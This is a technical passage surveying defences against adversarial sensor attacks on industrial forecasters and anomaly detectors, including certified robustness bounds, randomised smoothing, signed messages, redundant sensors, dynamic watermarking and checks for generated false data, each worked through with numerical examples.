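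Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, avoid the need for disturbances by altering normal data. ARTA trains two neural networks together. The first is an autoencoder, which serves as the detector. The second, the generator, chooses a number M between 0 and 1 for each time step and applies it to every sensor:

altered reading = M × reading + (1 − M) × the sensor's average in that window

If a thermometer reads 42 °F and its average is 38 °F, M = 1 leaves the reading at 42 °F, M = 0.5 changes it to 40 °F and M = 0 changes it to 38 °F. The generator learns to raise the anomaly score by altering only a few time steps, and the detector learns to keep the score low for both the original and the altered data. Only the detector is needed after training.

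The published formula for the generator doesn't match this description. It penalises the sum of the M values, which encourages the generator to replace more readings, because a low M replaces a reading and a high M keeps it. A penalty on 1 − M would keep the alterations sparse. The formula may be a misprint, but anyone who rebuilds the method needs to know which version produced the results.

Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA on ten datasets from TSB-AD, a benchmark designed to avoid the faulty labels and lenient scoring of earlier ones. They measured performance with VUS-PR, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and several tolerances for alarm timing. A perfect detector would score 1. ARTA had the highest score on seven datasets, but on two of these it tied with principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler statistical method. ARTA averaged 0.40 over the ten datasets,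 compared with 0.395 for FOLD, a recent competitor that scored 0.82 on one dataset where ARTA scored 0.35.

The comparison with ARTA's own detector is more informative. The same autoencoder averaged 0.23 without the generator and 0.29 with a generator that did not adapt to the detector, so much of the gain comes from training the two networks against each other. The gain also depends on how heavily training weights the altered data. The average fell to 0.23 at the lowest weight tested and 0.27 at the highest. Choosing a good weight by this score requires labelled anomalies, which many plants lack.

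Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA's robustness only against random noise. On three datasets, they replaced 1% to 20% of the values with extremes, or added noise in which each error partly carried over to the next time step. ARTA's scores fell more slowly than those of three other detectors. These results are useful evidence about how ARTA handles faulty sensors, but not about how it handles attacks, because no test used a perturbation computed against the finished detector.

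An attacker may want to trigger false alarms or conceal real anomalies, and ARTA also trains the detector against only the first of these goals, because its generator makes normal data look abnormal. This training could even make concealment easier. If the detector learns to ignore readings that someone has moved towards their average, an attacker might hide a warming cold store by reporting temperatures close to the average. Judging by its benchmark scores, ARTA still seems to recognise unconcealed anomalies, but finding out whether it has this weakness would require testing it on concealed ones.

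## Proving a limit on the damage

A failed attack on ARTA wouldn't prove that the detector has no weakness, because the search could have missed the worst alteration. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a budget can move a model's output beyond a stated bound. The formula for linear forecasters is already a certificate, since it shows that changes of up to 1 °F per reading can't move the toy forecast by more than 480 MW. Neural networks need other methods, which usually give a bound larger than the worst shift an attacker could cause.

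### A bound on movement

Most research on certificates concerns classifiers, where the proof states that the label stays the same. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built an image classifier that labelled 49% of test images correctly and provably kept those labels under any perturbation with an L2 size below 0.5. A forecast has no label to keep, and almost any alteration moves it a little. A certificate for a forecaster f therefore states:

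|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ B, for every perturbation δ within the budget

An analyst can fix the budget and calculate B, or fix the largest acceptable B and look for the largest budget that keeps B within that limit. This largest budget is called the certified radius. For the toy forecaster, a budget of 1 °F per reading gives B = 480 MW, and a maximum B of 240 MW gives a certified radius of 0.5 °F.

B limits how far an attack can move the forecast, so the total error can be as large as B plus the error of the clean forecast. A forecaster that always predicts average demand has B = 0 because its output never changes, but its forecasts can still be inaccurate.

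An attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible shift in a forecast, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If PGD moves a forecast by 300 MW and a certificate gives a bound of 700 MW, the worst possible shift is between 300 and 700 MW.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each reading with the range of values that the budget allows, then calculates the range that each unit of the network can produce, layer by layer. A unit's lowest output combines the lowest inputs where the weights are positive with the highest inputs where they are negative:

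lowest output = b + sum of (positive weight × lowest input) + sum of (negative weight × highest input)

Swapping "lowest" and "highest" gives the top of the range.

A small example is the forecaster that adds 20 MW for every degree above or below 65 °F, which a network with two units per reading can represent. One unit calculates T − 65 and responds to warmth, and the other calculates 65 − T and responds to cold. Each unit then replaces any negative value with zero, a standard step in neural networks. The table shows the calculation for one reading of 66 °F with a budget of 3 °F.

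| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading T | 63 °F | 69 °F |
| Warm unit, T − 65 | −2 | 4 |
| Cold unit, 65 − T | −4 | 2 |
| Warm unit, negatives set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Cold unit, negatives set to zero | 0 | 2 |
| Added load, 20 × (warm + cold) | 0 MW | 120 MW |

The bottom of the range is exact, because a reading of 65 °F adds no load. The top, 120 MW, is too high, because the same hour would have to be 69 °F for the warm unit and 63 °F for the cold unit. The real maximum is 80 MW, at 69 °F. The method overestimates the top because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same temperature.

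With 24 such readings, the clean forecast includes 480 MW of temperature-related load, and the interval method allows up to 2,880 MW. The method therefore certifies that an attacker can raise the forecast by at most 2,400 MW, while the true limit is 1,440 MW. In a deep network, this overestimate can grow from layer to layer until the bound is too loose to be useful.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to keep their interval bounds small, and the networks adapted in a way that removed much of the slack in the bounds. The method resembles adversarial training, but it uses an upper bound on the worst error instead of searching for a damaging perturbation, so it can't overlook one that PGD would miss. A utility is unlikely to get similarly tight bounds for a forecaster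 trained in the ordinary way.

The method suits sensor data in that each input has its own interval. The analyst can allow a change of 1 °F in one thermometer's reading and 2 °F in another's, let a pump's status range from 0 to 1, and leave the calendar inputs fixed, so that each channel's budget matches the threat model.

### Averaging forecasts of noisy windows

Interval bounds require the network's weights. Randomised smoothing needs only the ability to run the forecaster:

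1. Make many copies of the input window.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, to every reading in every copy.
3. Run the forecaster on each copy.
4. Use the average of the forecasts, or their median, as the final forecast.

Unlike noise augmentation, smoothing doesn't require retraining the forecaster. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) names this as smoothing's main advantage. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) used smoothing to certify forecasters that predict a range of outcomes. The same year, Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to forecasters that predict several series at once, as part of their comparison of forecasting defences.

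#### The mean

Suppose an attacker alters the window by δ, and d is the L2 size of that change. The noisy copies of the true window form a cloud around it, and the copies of the altered window form an identical cloud a distance d away. If d is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the forecaster receives nearly the same mixture of inputs in both cases. The share of the clouds that doesn't overlap is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. If all forecasts lie within a range of width R, the average can move by at most:

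R × (2Φ(d/2σ) − 1)

Suppose the utility limits the toy forecaster's output to between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so that R = 3,000 MW, and sets σ to 5 °F. If each of the 24 readings is off by 1 °F, d is √24, or about 4.9 °F. Then d/2σ is 0.49, the non-overlapping share is about 38%, and the bound is about 1,130 MW.

The utility can tighten this limit a little by using the value of the smoothed forecast. The 1,130 MW limit applies to the least favourable starting point, and a forecast in the middle of the range can move by at most about 1,010 MW. That is still more than twice the 480 MW an attacker can achieve.

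#### The median

The median has a different bound. When the window moves by d, the new median must lie between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) quantiles of the original noisy forecasts. Here d/σ is 0.98, so these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

For the toy forecaster, noise of 5 °F in each of 24 readings gives forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 × √24 × 5, or about 490 MW. The 16th and 84th percentiles lie 0.98 standard deviations from the median, which is exactly 480 MW, the same as the true worst shift. The result doesn't depend on σ, because more noise increases the standard deviation and reduces the number of standard deviations between the median and the percentiles used by the same factor.

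The two bounds differ because the mean bound uses only the range of the forecasts, while the median bound uses the actual spread of the noisy forecasts, which is moderate and regular for the toy forecaster. The mean bound therefore has to hold for every forecaster whose outputs stay between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, including one that predicts 6,500 MW for every window on one side of a boundary and 9,500 MW for every window on the other. If the boundary lies midway between the true and altered windows, 31% of the noisy copies give 9,500 MW before the attack and 69% do afterwards, so the average moves by the full 1,130 MW.

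Averaging can work better than taking the median when a forecaster's output jumps suddenly, because it softens the jump that the median passes on. For the forecaster with the jump, the attack shifts the median by 3,000 MW, from 6,500 MW to 9,500 MW.

Extreme outputs affect the median much less than the mean. If one noisy copy in a thousand produced a forecast of 1,000,000 MW, it would add about 1,000 MW to the mean and barely change the median. The bound for the mean also holds only if the outputs have a fixed range. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed median smoothing because mean smoothing had failed to give certificates for regression, and used it to certify the positions of objects in images.

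#### What the noise costs

Increasing σ reduces the mean bound, but partly by making the forecast less sensitive to real changes in temperature. With σ = 20 °F, the bound falls from 1,130 to about 290 MW, which is less than the 480 MW by which the original forecast can move. At that noise level, the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of almost 2,000 MW, so the utility's limits cut off many of them, and their average responds less to any change in temperature. When the whole day really is 1 °F warmer, a smoothed forecast in the middle of the range rises by about 265 MW instead of 480 MW.

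Longer windows weaken the bound on the mean. A change of 1 °F in each of 168 hourly readings has an L2 norm of 13 °F. With σ = 5 °F, the bound then grows to about 2,400 MW, or 80% of the range.

The utility also has to estimate the percentiles from a limited number of noisy copies, so its bound could be wrong. To be 99.9% sure of exceeding the true 84th percentile with 1,000 copies, it would have to use roughly the 87th percentile of its sample, which would typically raise the toy forecaster's certificate from 480 MW to about 560 MW. With 10,000 copies, the certificate would be about 500 MW. Even at 99.9% confidence per window, an hourly forecaster could have about nine invalid bounds a year.

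### Adding the slope

A forecaster that responds steadily to temperature moves less in the worst case than one with a sudden jump, but a certificate based only on the range can't distinguish them. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, July 2026) presents certificates that also use the variance C of the noisy forecasts and the gradient G of the smoothed forecast. The gradient's L2 size, ‖G‖, is the smoothed forecast's steepest slope.

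With the variance alone, the largest possible shift of the mean is:

√C × √(exp(d²/σ²) − 1)

This formula needs no fixed range. For the toy forecaster, √C is 490 MW and d²/σ² is 0.96, so the bound is 622 MW. Adding the gradient changes the formula to:

d × ‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) × √(exp(d²/σ²) − 1 − d²/σ²)

The first term is the shift that a straight-line response would produce. In the second term, σ²‖G‖² is the variance that the straight line explains, so C − σ²‖G‖² is the variance due to curves and jumps. The toy forecaster has no curves or jumps, so the second term is zero and the bound equals the exact answer, 4.9 × 98 = 480 MW. If curves and jumps caused 10% of the variance, the bound would be about 580 MW.

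The table compares the certificates for the toy forecaster when an attack alters all 24 readings by up to 1 °F each, with σ = 5 °F and enough noisy copies to ignore sampling error.

| Certificate | Information used | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Weights | 480 MW |
| Mean smoothing | Range of 3,000 MW | 1,130 MW |
| Mean smoothing | Variance | 622 MW |
| Mean smoothing | Variance and gradient | 480 MW |
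| Median smoothing | 16th and 84th percentiles | 480 MW |

Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-smoothing, which discards the most extreme noisy outputs and averages the rest. The α-smoothing certificate depends on the share of noisy outputs that fall inside an acceptable region, but does not account for how far outside the others fall or in which direction the outputs are moving. It also guarantees closeness to the original model's output, whereas Zhang and Frank's certificate applies to the smoothed output, which is what the user receives.

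Their main test used images, not sensor readings. A neural network estimated how far someone had rotated a handwritten digit, and the certificate had to guarantee that the estimate would move by no more than 10°. Over 100 images, the average certified radius was 0.210, about 1.8 times the 0.120 for α-smoothing. The version that used the variance but not the gradient reached only 0.090, so the gradient accounts for the improvement. At a radius of 0.15, 95% of the estimates were both certified and within 10° of the truth, compared with 39% for α-smoothing.

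These radii are small. If an attacker spread a change of 0.210 evenly over the image's 784 pixels, each pixel would change by only 0.0075. The gradient method worked best with much more noise than α-smoothing did. Among images certified to a radius of 0.05, its average error was 4.4°, compared with 3.6° for α-smoothing.

In a second test, a network estimated people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years. The average radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing, which failed to certify 59 of the 100 photographs. The gain therefore isn't limited to angles. Neither test measures the gain for a load forecaster, whose response may have more or fewer sudden changes.

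The proof assumes exact values of C and G, but Zhang and Frank estimate them from noisy copies with a method that is reliable only for large samples. When they attacked 100 certified digits, PGD broke the guarantee on two of them, once at only 39% of the certified radius. They attribute this to sampling error and count the other 98 as sound, but PGD can miss damaging perturbations, so the true number of failures could be higher. For 82 of the images, PGD found a violation within its search limit, on average at 3.4 times the certified radius, so the certificate is probably conservative for most images.

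### Shifts in time

All the smoothing bounds so far use L2, which treats a small delay as a large change. For example, the hourly temperature series 60, 60, 70, 60, 60 °F and 60, 60, 60, 70, 60 °F contain the same peak one hour apart, yet their L2 distance is 14.1 °F.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares series after aligning them in time. It matches each reading in one series with one or more readings in the other, under three rules: the first readings match, the last readings match, and the matching never skips a reading or goes backwards. The distance is:

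DTW = the smallest possible √(sum of the squared differences between matched readings)

In the example, the two peaks match each other and the other readings match values of 60 °F, so the DTW distance is zero.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu et al., May 2026) presents the first certified detector with a guarantee for DTW distance. The method can wrap any existing detector that produces an anomaly score. It adds noise to a window, denoises it, and compares the median score with the alarm threshold. Because a detector makes a yes-or-no decision, the certificate guarantees an unchanged output, so no alteration within a certain DTW distance can create or suppress the alarm.

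The proof first uses the percentile bound to find an L2 radius r within which the median score stays on the same side of the threshold, then converts r into a DTW radius. Some shifts have a DTW distance of zero, so a DTW radius is possible only if r is large enough to cover them.

To allow for shifts, the method draws an envelope around the window, from the lowest to the highest reading within w time steps of each point. The slack at each point is the distance from the reading to the farther edge of the envelope. With w = 1, the first series above has a slack of 10 °F at the peak and at each of its neighbours, and none elsewhere. The total slack s, measured as an L2 size, is √300, or 17.3 °F. If r is no larger than s, the certified radius is zero. Otherwise the theorem gives:

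DTW radius = √(M² + r² − s²) − M

where M is the largest slack at any one point. With r = 20 °F, this is 4.1 °F.

The published proof doesn't support a radius that large. It assumes that an attacker does best by leaving the envelope at a single point, but an attacker who spreads the excess over all three points with slack can move the series 20 °F from the original in L2 while leaving the envelope by only 2.7 °F. In general, the argument proves a radius of r − s. The larger radius may still be correct, because the envelope underestimates the real DTW distance, but it needs another proof. Using r − s instead doesn't change which windows have a radius above zero.

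Liu's group tested the method on eight public datasets with three detectors, using σ = 0.5, windows of 50 time steps and w = 4. The table shows some of the results. They used a lenient version of F1 that credits a detector with finding a whole anomaly even if it flags only part of one.

| Data | Detector | F1, before → after smoothing | Windows with a radius above zero | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
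| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 → 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |
| Computer servers | DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 → 0.733 | 93.9% | 0.255 |
| Mars rover | COUTA | 0.911 → 0.706 | 55.9% | 0.057 |
| Solar activity (SWAN) | TimesNet | 0.770 → 0.773 | 10.6% | 0.013 |
| Credit cards | COUTA | 0.192 → 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

The share of certified windows is a poor measure on its own. In the credit-card result, almost every decision was provably stable even though the detector had become nearly useless.

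The radii are also modest. The experiments used the same noise level for every dataset, which suggests that the data were standardised. In that case, a radius of 0.189 for a temperature with a standard deviation of 10 °F would allow a total change of 1.9 °F across all the readings in the window. Several of the largest reported radii, including 2.35 on the rover data, can't be right, because the stated settings (1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence) limit the radius to about 1.23.

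The researchers then attacked the COUTA detector with a DTW budget of 1.0. On the server data, F1 was 0.25 without a defence, 0.39 with a smoothed detector certified for L2, and 0.46 with the new one. On one single-channel dataset, the corresponding scores were 0.08, 0.76, and 0.95. The budget was much larger than most certified radii, so these results are evidence from one attack, not guarantees.

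Each decision requires 1,000 noisy copies, which is practical for a detector that runs every 15 minutes but demanding for one that runs every second. A longer window also weakens the guarantee. On the server data, lengthening it from 10 to 200 time steps reduced the share of COUTA's decisions with a radius above zero from 93% to 41%.

### A few inputs with any values

An L0 certificate suits an intruder who takes over one sensor and can report anything, because it limits only the number of altered inputs.

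Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, obtain such certificates by training many small models on separate groups of inputs. An altered input can affect only the one model that uses it. For regression, the final forecast is the median of the models' forecasts, and the certificate comes from counting. In an earlier paper on poisoning, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that the median of an odd number of forecasts stays at or below a limit as long as the number of replaced forecasts is no more than:

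(number of forecasts at or below the limit) − (number needed for a majority)

Suppose five models forecast 7,900, 8,000, 8,050, 8,100 and 8,400 MW, and the utility wants to know whether an attacker could push the median above 8,300 MW. The median stays below that limit as long as three forecasts do. Four are below it now, so an attacker who controls only one model can't push the median over. An attacker who controls two could replace two of the low forecasts with huge values, which would raise the median to 8,400 MW.

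Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on a weather dataset, where the task was to predict temperature to within 3 °C from 128 inputs such as date, latitude and longitude. With an ensemble of 21 models, the method guaranteed this accuracy for at least half of the test cases even if an attacker altered any four inputs. The best earlier method, randomised ablation, which repeatedly hides random subsets of the inputs, gave the same guarantee against only one altered input. The new method's guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling. Each prediction took about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for randomised ablation, because the new method runs each of its models once instead of evaluating up to 100,000 partial inputs.

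The protection reduced accuracy. With a typical guarantee of one altered input, 85% of the predictions were within 3 °C, and with a guarantee of four, 76% were. Randomised ablation reached 75% with its guarantee of one. With the inputs split, no model can learn how inputs in different groups interact, and each model must forecast reasonably well from its own share. This is easier with 128 inputs than with the handful of channels many load forecasters use. With three models, the certificate can never cover more than one altered input.

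The weather data were a table of separate cases, not a time series. For a load forecaster, the inputs should be grouped according to the threat model, so that all readings from one sensor, controller or data provider go to the same small model. Otherwise one compromised device could affect every model. With this grouping, the guarantee is expressed as the number of systems an intruder would have to take over. It also covers changes to the same inputs in the training data, which the smoothing and interval certificates don't.

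### When a valid certificate isn't enough

A certificate applies only to attacks within the budget it assumes. If the utility certifies its forecast for errors of 1 °F per reading, but the attacker controls a feed in which errors of 3 °F pass unnoticed, the toy forecast can move by 1,440 MW. The proof of a 480 MW limit is still correct for 1 °F errors, but it doesn't cover this attack. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can alter a channel that the budget treats as fixed, or delay a signal when the certificate uses L2.

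The certificate covers only alterations within the budget, but an alteration outside the budget isn't always more harmful than one within it. For example, raising one reading by 9 °F exceeds an L2 budget of 4.9 °F but moves the toy forecast by only 180 MW.

An attacker can also do harm without exceeding the bound. The simulated grid of Chen and colleagues held 240 MW in reserve for a forecast of 8,000 MW. A forecast certified to move by no more than 480 MW could still leave that grid short of power. If ordinary errors already use 100 MW of the reserve, the certified shift must be no more than 140 MW, which for the toy forecaster means a budget of about 0.3 °F per reading. A typical thermometer, accurate to 1 °F, could be off by more than that without any attacker.

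A detector's output can be wrong and still be certified. If a detector misses a disturbance in a window with a large certified radius, the proof shows only that small changes to the readings won't make it raise the alarm.

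## Adding evidence the attacker does not control

Robust training and certificates use only the readings a model receives. An operator can also check those readings against other information, such as a signature, a separate sensor, a law of physics or the plant's response to a secret signal. Each check fails if the attacker can also alter the extra information.

### Signed messages

A digital signature is a code that a device calculates from a message and a secret key. The receiver uses a matching key to check that the message came from that device and that nobody has changed it. An attacker who changes 46 °F to 43 °F on the way from the cold store to the monitoring system can't produce a valid signature for the new value. The message also needs a timestamp or counter, or the attacker could resend yesterday's signed readings.

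Many industrial networks still don't sign their messages, although MeriTalk reports that secure versions of the common industrial protocols have existed for over two decades. In February 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on why operators rarely use them, based on interviews in five sectors, including water and energy. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, upgrading a component can cost as much as buying it did. Some protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that older devices couldn't sign them in time and that an expired credential could block a critical safety message.

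Many of the operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. Signing protects a message from changes but leaves it readable. CISA recommends signing messages broadly and encrypting only sensitive data such as passwords. A cheaper alternative is a gateway that secures the traffic of older devices, but it leaves the path between the sensor and the gateway unprotected. The added delay is not a problem for a utility that receives 24 temperature forecasts once a day.

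A signature can't show that the reading is true, and authorised people can be attackers too. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) cites a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a disgruntled former employee issued commands that caused a series of faults.

### Three thermometers and a median

Suppose three thermometers in one room read 70.1, 69.9 and 70.0 °F, and an attacker changes the third reading to 75.0 °F. The mean rises from 70.0 to 71.7 °F, but the median rises only to 70.1 °F. If the attacker did this in all 24 hours of the toy forecaster's window, the forecast would shift by 800 MW with the mean and 48 MW with the median. Changing the third reading to 150 °F would not move the median any further, because with one false value the median always stays within the range of the two true ones.

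The median fails once the attacker falsifies two of the three thermometers in the same direction. With readings of 70.1, 75.0 and 75.0 °F, the median is 75.0 °F, which is further from the true temperature than the mean of 73.4 °F. The median of five thermometers can withstand two false readings, and the median of seven can withstand three. When there is no attack, the median is slightly less accurate than the mean, with a typical error about 16% larger for three thermometers with normally distributed errors.

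The protection that extra thermometers provide depends on how many of them one attacker can reach. Three thermometers on the same controller offer little protection against an intruder who takes over that controller, so at least two need separate wiring and logins. Using different designs helps against electromagnetic interference like that in the experiments by Tu and colleagues, because the same signal is unlikely to shift the readings of different circuits by the same amount. Neither precaution helps if someone heats the air around all three. Placing them further apart would help, but their true readings would then differ more, so the operator would have to tolerate larger disagreements.

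### Protected meters and balance equations

A power grid has too many meters to install three of each. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) consider it infeasible to secure every meter in such a widely spread system. They cite earlier defences that protect a few carefully selected measurements.

Protecting a set of meters whose readings together determine the whole state of the grid prevents hidden attacks that add Hc to the readings. Such an attack leaves the residuals unchanged, but the attacker can't change a protected reading, so the entry of Hc for each protected meter must be zero. Because the protected readings determine the whole state, only c = 0 meets all these conditions. In the room with three thermometers, protecting one is enough to expose a shared offset, because the attacker can no longer raise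 all three.

To protect a grid with n unknowns completely, the operator must protect at least n readings. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of generated false data used a simulated 118-node grid with 591 readings and 235 unknowns, so the operator would have to protect at least 235 of the readings. Protecting fewer still rules out some attacks. The calculation uses the linear model, so it is only approximate for a real grid.

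A balance equation gives a similar check in a water plant. Suppose a tank has an area of 10 m² and 2 m³ more water flows in each hour than flows out. The level should rise by 20 cm an hour, so an attacker who reports a constant level creates a 20 cm discrepancy in the first hour. Flow meter errors limit how strict the check can be. If each meter measures about 20 m³ an hour with an error of up to 1%, their combined error can reach 0.4 m³, or 4 cm of water, every hour, so an attacker could hide a false drift of about that size. An attacker who controls the level sensor and either flow meter can make the equation balance with any false level. A leak can break the balance without an attack.

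### A second weather provider

The utility that buys its temperature forecasts can't measure tomorrow's temperature, but it can buy a second forecast. Suppose the two providers' daily averages normally agree to within 1.5 °F, and the utility raises an alarm when they differ by more. On a day when the unaltered forecasts agree exactly, an attacker who controls the first provider's feed can raise its average by 1.5 °F without triggering the alarm. This moves the toy model's forecast by 720 MW, or by 360 MW if the utility gives its model the average of the two temperature forecasts.

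The attacker can change a forecast more without being detected when the providers already disagree. If the second provider's forecast is 1 °F warmer than the first's, the attacker can raise the first by 2.5 °F before the alarm sounds. An alarm doesn't show which provider is wrong, so the utility needs a third forecast or someone to investigate.

Forecasts from two companies may not be independent. One company may resell the other's data, or both may start from the same satellite observations. Imgrund and colleagues attacked the weather model GenCast by altering the data it starts from, and false observations of that kind could reach several providers at once.

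### Test signals

According to Satchidanandan and Kumar, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop. The operator can expose such a replay by adding a small, secret random signal to the commands sent to the equipment, then checking whether the sensor values reflect it. A replayed recording fails this check because it contains the response to an earlier signal. Researchers call this method dynamic or physical watermarking.

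Satchidanandan and Kumar explain it with a simple model, which also fits a cold store:

xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + b × uₜ + wₜ₊₁

Here x is the true temperature, u is the refrigeration command, w is random disturbance, and the operator knows a and b. The controller calculates its usual command from the reported temperature and adds the secret signal e. Without e, an attacker who knows the control rule can work out every command and simulate believable temperatures without looking at the real ones.

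The operator predicts each reading from the previous reported one and the command, then calculates the variance of the residuals in two ways. The first includes e in the prediction, so only the variance of the disturbances should remain. The second leaves e out, so the variance should be larger by the amount e contributes. Suppose the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2 °F (a variance of 0.04) and e moves the temperature with a standard deviation of 0.1 °F (a variance of 0.01).

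| Reported temperatures | Check with the signal included | Check with the signal left out |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Simulated, noise variance 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Simulated, noise variance 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Simulated, noise variance 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

An attacker can adjust the simulated noise to pass either check, but not both, because the simulated readings don't contain the response to e. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove a more general result for sensors that measure the true temperature and distort it. If the sensors' reports pass both checks over an unlimited time, the average squared distortion must be zero.

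That guarantee concerns an average over unlimited time, which a false reading lasting one hour does not affect. In practice, the operator must also decide from limited data. With the variances in the table and a 5% false-alarm rate, the first check needs about 200 readings to catch roughly three in four simulated series. At one reading an hour, that takes more than eight days. Doubling the size of the signal reduces the number of readings needed to about 20.

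A stronger signal also disturbs the process more. In this model, the weaker signal increases the variance of the store's temperature by 25%, and the stronger one doubles it. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the same trade-off between detection and control.

Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, vary the signal's strength to limit the loss of control quality it causes. Their program learns by trial and error to keep the signal weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the monitor detects signs of an attack. They tested it against replayed readings on a software emulator of a machine-tool controller, a simulated mechanical system and a physical motor. They report faster detection and less loss of control quality than with signals of fixed strength. The method needs a simulator fitted to normal data and separate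 tuning for each process.

Checks that rely on a test signal can also misclassify an unusual disturbance as an attack. In *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017) simulated autonomous vehicles and found that they could not distinguish a sensor attack from wind using badly designed checks, but could do so using their own checks, which included a model of the wind.

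The method fails if the attacker learns the signal or controls the equipment that adds it. Satchidanandan and Kumar also assume a secure network. *Smart Grids Secured By Dynamic Watermarking* (Davis, Kish and Singh, 2024) concludes that test signals can't guarantee a grid's security without one. Test signals therefore complement signed messages instead of replacing them. They also require a process that the operator can influence, so the operator can't use them to check a weather forecast.

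### Missing measurement noise

Ordinary measurement noise can expose false readings in a similar way, because a neural network that generates them may leave the noise out. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a two-sided check for power grids based on this idea, which raises an alarm when the residuals are unusually small or unusually large.

The noise disappears because developers train the generators to minimise squared error. Suppose a meter on a 100 MW line is equally likely to read 99 or 101 MW. A generator that always outputs 100 MW has an average squared error of 1, while one that picks 99 or 101 MW at random has an average of 2, so training favours the smooth output. The missing noise is hard to see in the raw readings because demand changes them far more than noise does. State estimation removes the variation that the state of the grid explains and leaves residuals that are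 mostly noise.

The signal is strong in a large grid because there are many more readings than unknowns. The 14-node test grid had 68 readings and 27 unknowns, and the total squared residual, J, was normally about 40. The check accepted values between roughly 25 and 60, but false data typically gave values between 2 and 10. In the 118-node grid, J was typically about 355 for normal data and 8 to 16 for false data.

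With only three thermometers, J averages 2 and falls below 0.5 in about 22% of genuine sets of readings, so a false set with a J of 0.5, a quarter of the average, would not stand out. An operator with few spare sensors would have to add up J over many hours to detect false readings.

The check caught 89% to 99% of the false data, but it had a false-alarm rate of about 4%, so an operator who ran it every 15 minutes would get almost four false alarms a day.

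Liu's group did not test attackers who add realistic noise, leaving that for future work, but it did test whether an attacker could evade the two-sided check by stopping the generator's training early, before the residuals became too small. At its weakest, the check still caught 61% of the false data from one generator and 66% from another. The residuals varied so much between sets of false readings that many fell above or below the normal range.

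A detector trained on examples of false data was more consistent. With 100 normal and 100 false examples, it caught about 99% or more of the false data under every type of noise tested, including types under which the two-sided check caught only 70% to 88%. Its false-alarm rate was higher, at 6% to 10%. But its false training examples came from the same generator as the false data it was tested on. Another neural network in the study, trained on older attacks of the form Hc, detected almost all of those attacks but none of the generated data.

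### Detectors for altered inputs

Some detectors look for signs that an input is adversarial by comparing it with known clean inputs. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the distances to an input's nearest neighbours are spread. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest clean windows, in increasing order, a common estimate is:

LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ))

A window with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 °F has an LID of about 1.7. One with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 °F has an LID of about 12.5, because it has no close neighbours and several at almost the same distance. The detector treats a high value as a sign that someone has moved the window away from the normal data.

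Unusual but genuine weather can have the same effect, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for alterations that keep the LID low. Detection has worked poorly on sensor data. In the *INTARG* tests of FGSM, a detector that compared inputs with their neighbours reached an F1 of only 0.165 to 0.369. General outlier detectors did no better on the generated grid data. One of them, an isolation forest set to flag about 5% of normal residuals, flagged at most 0.5% of the false ones, which were so small that they looked more normal than the real ones.

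Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose an attacker alters one window in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of altered windows and flags 5% of clean ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Such an alarm can justify a second measurement, but shutting down a plant for every alarm would do more harm than most attacks.

### Limiting the consequences

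Because some false readings will pass every check, operators also need to limit the harm a wrong output can cause. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* explains how to do this for systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published it on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

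The guidance asks operators to make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. For a load forecaster, the fallback could be a simple forecast based on the calendar and the utility's own demand records. An attacker who controls only the temperature feed can't alter this forecast.

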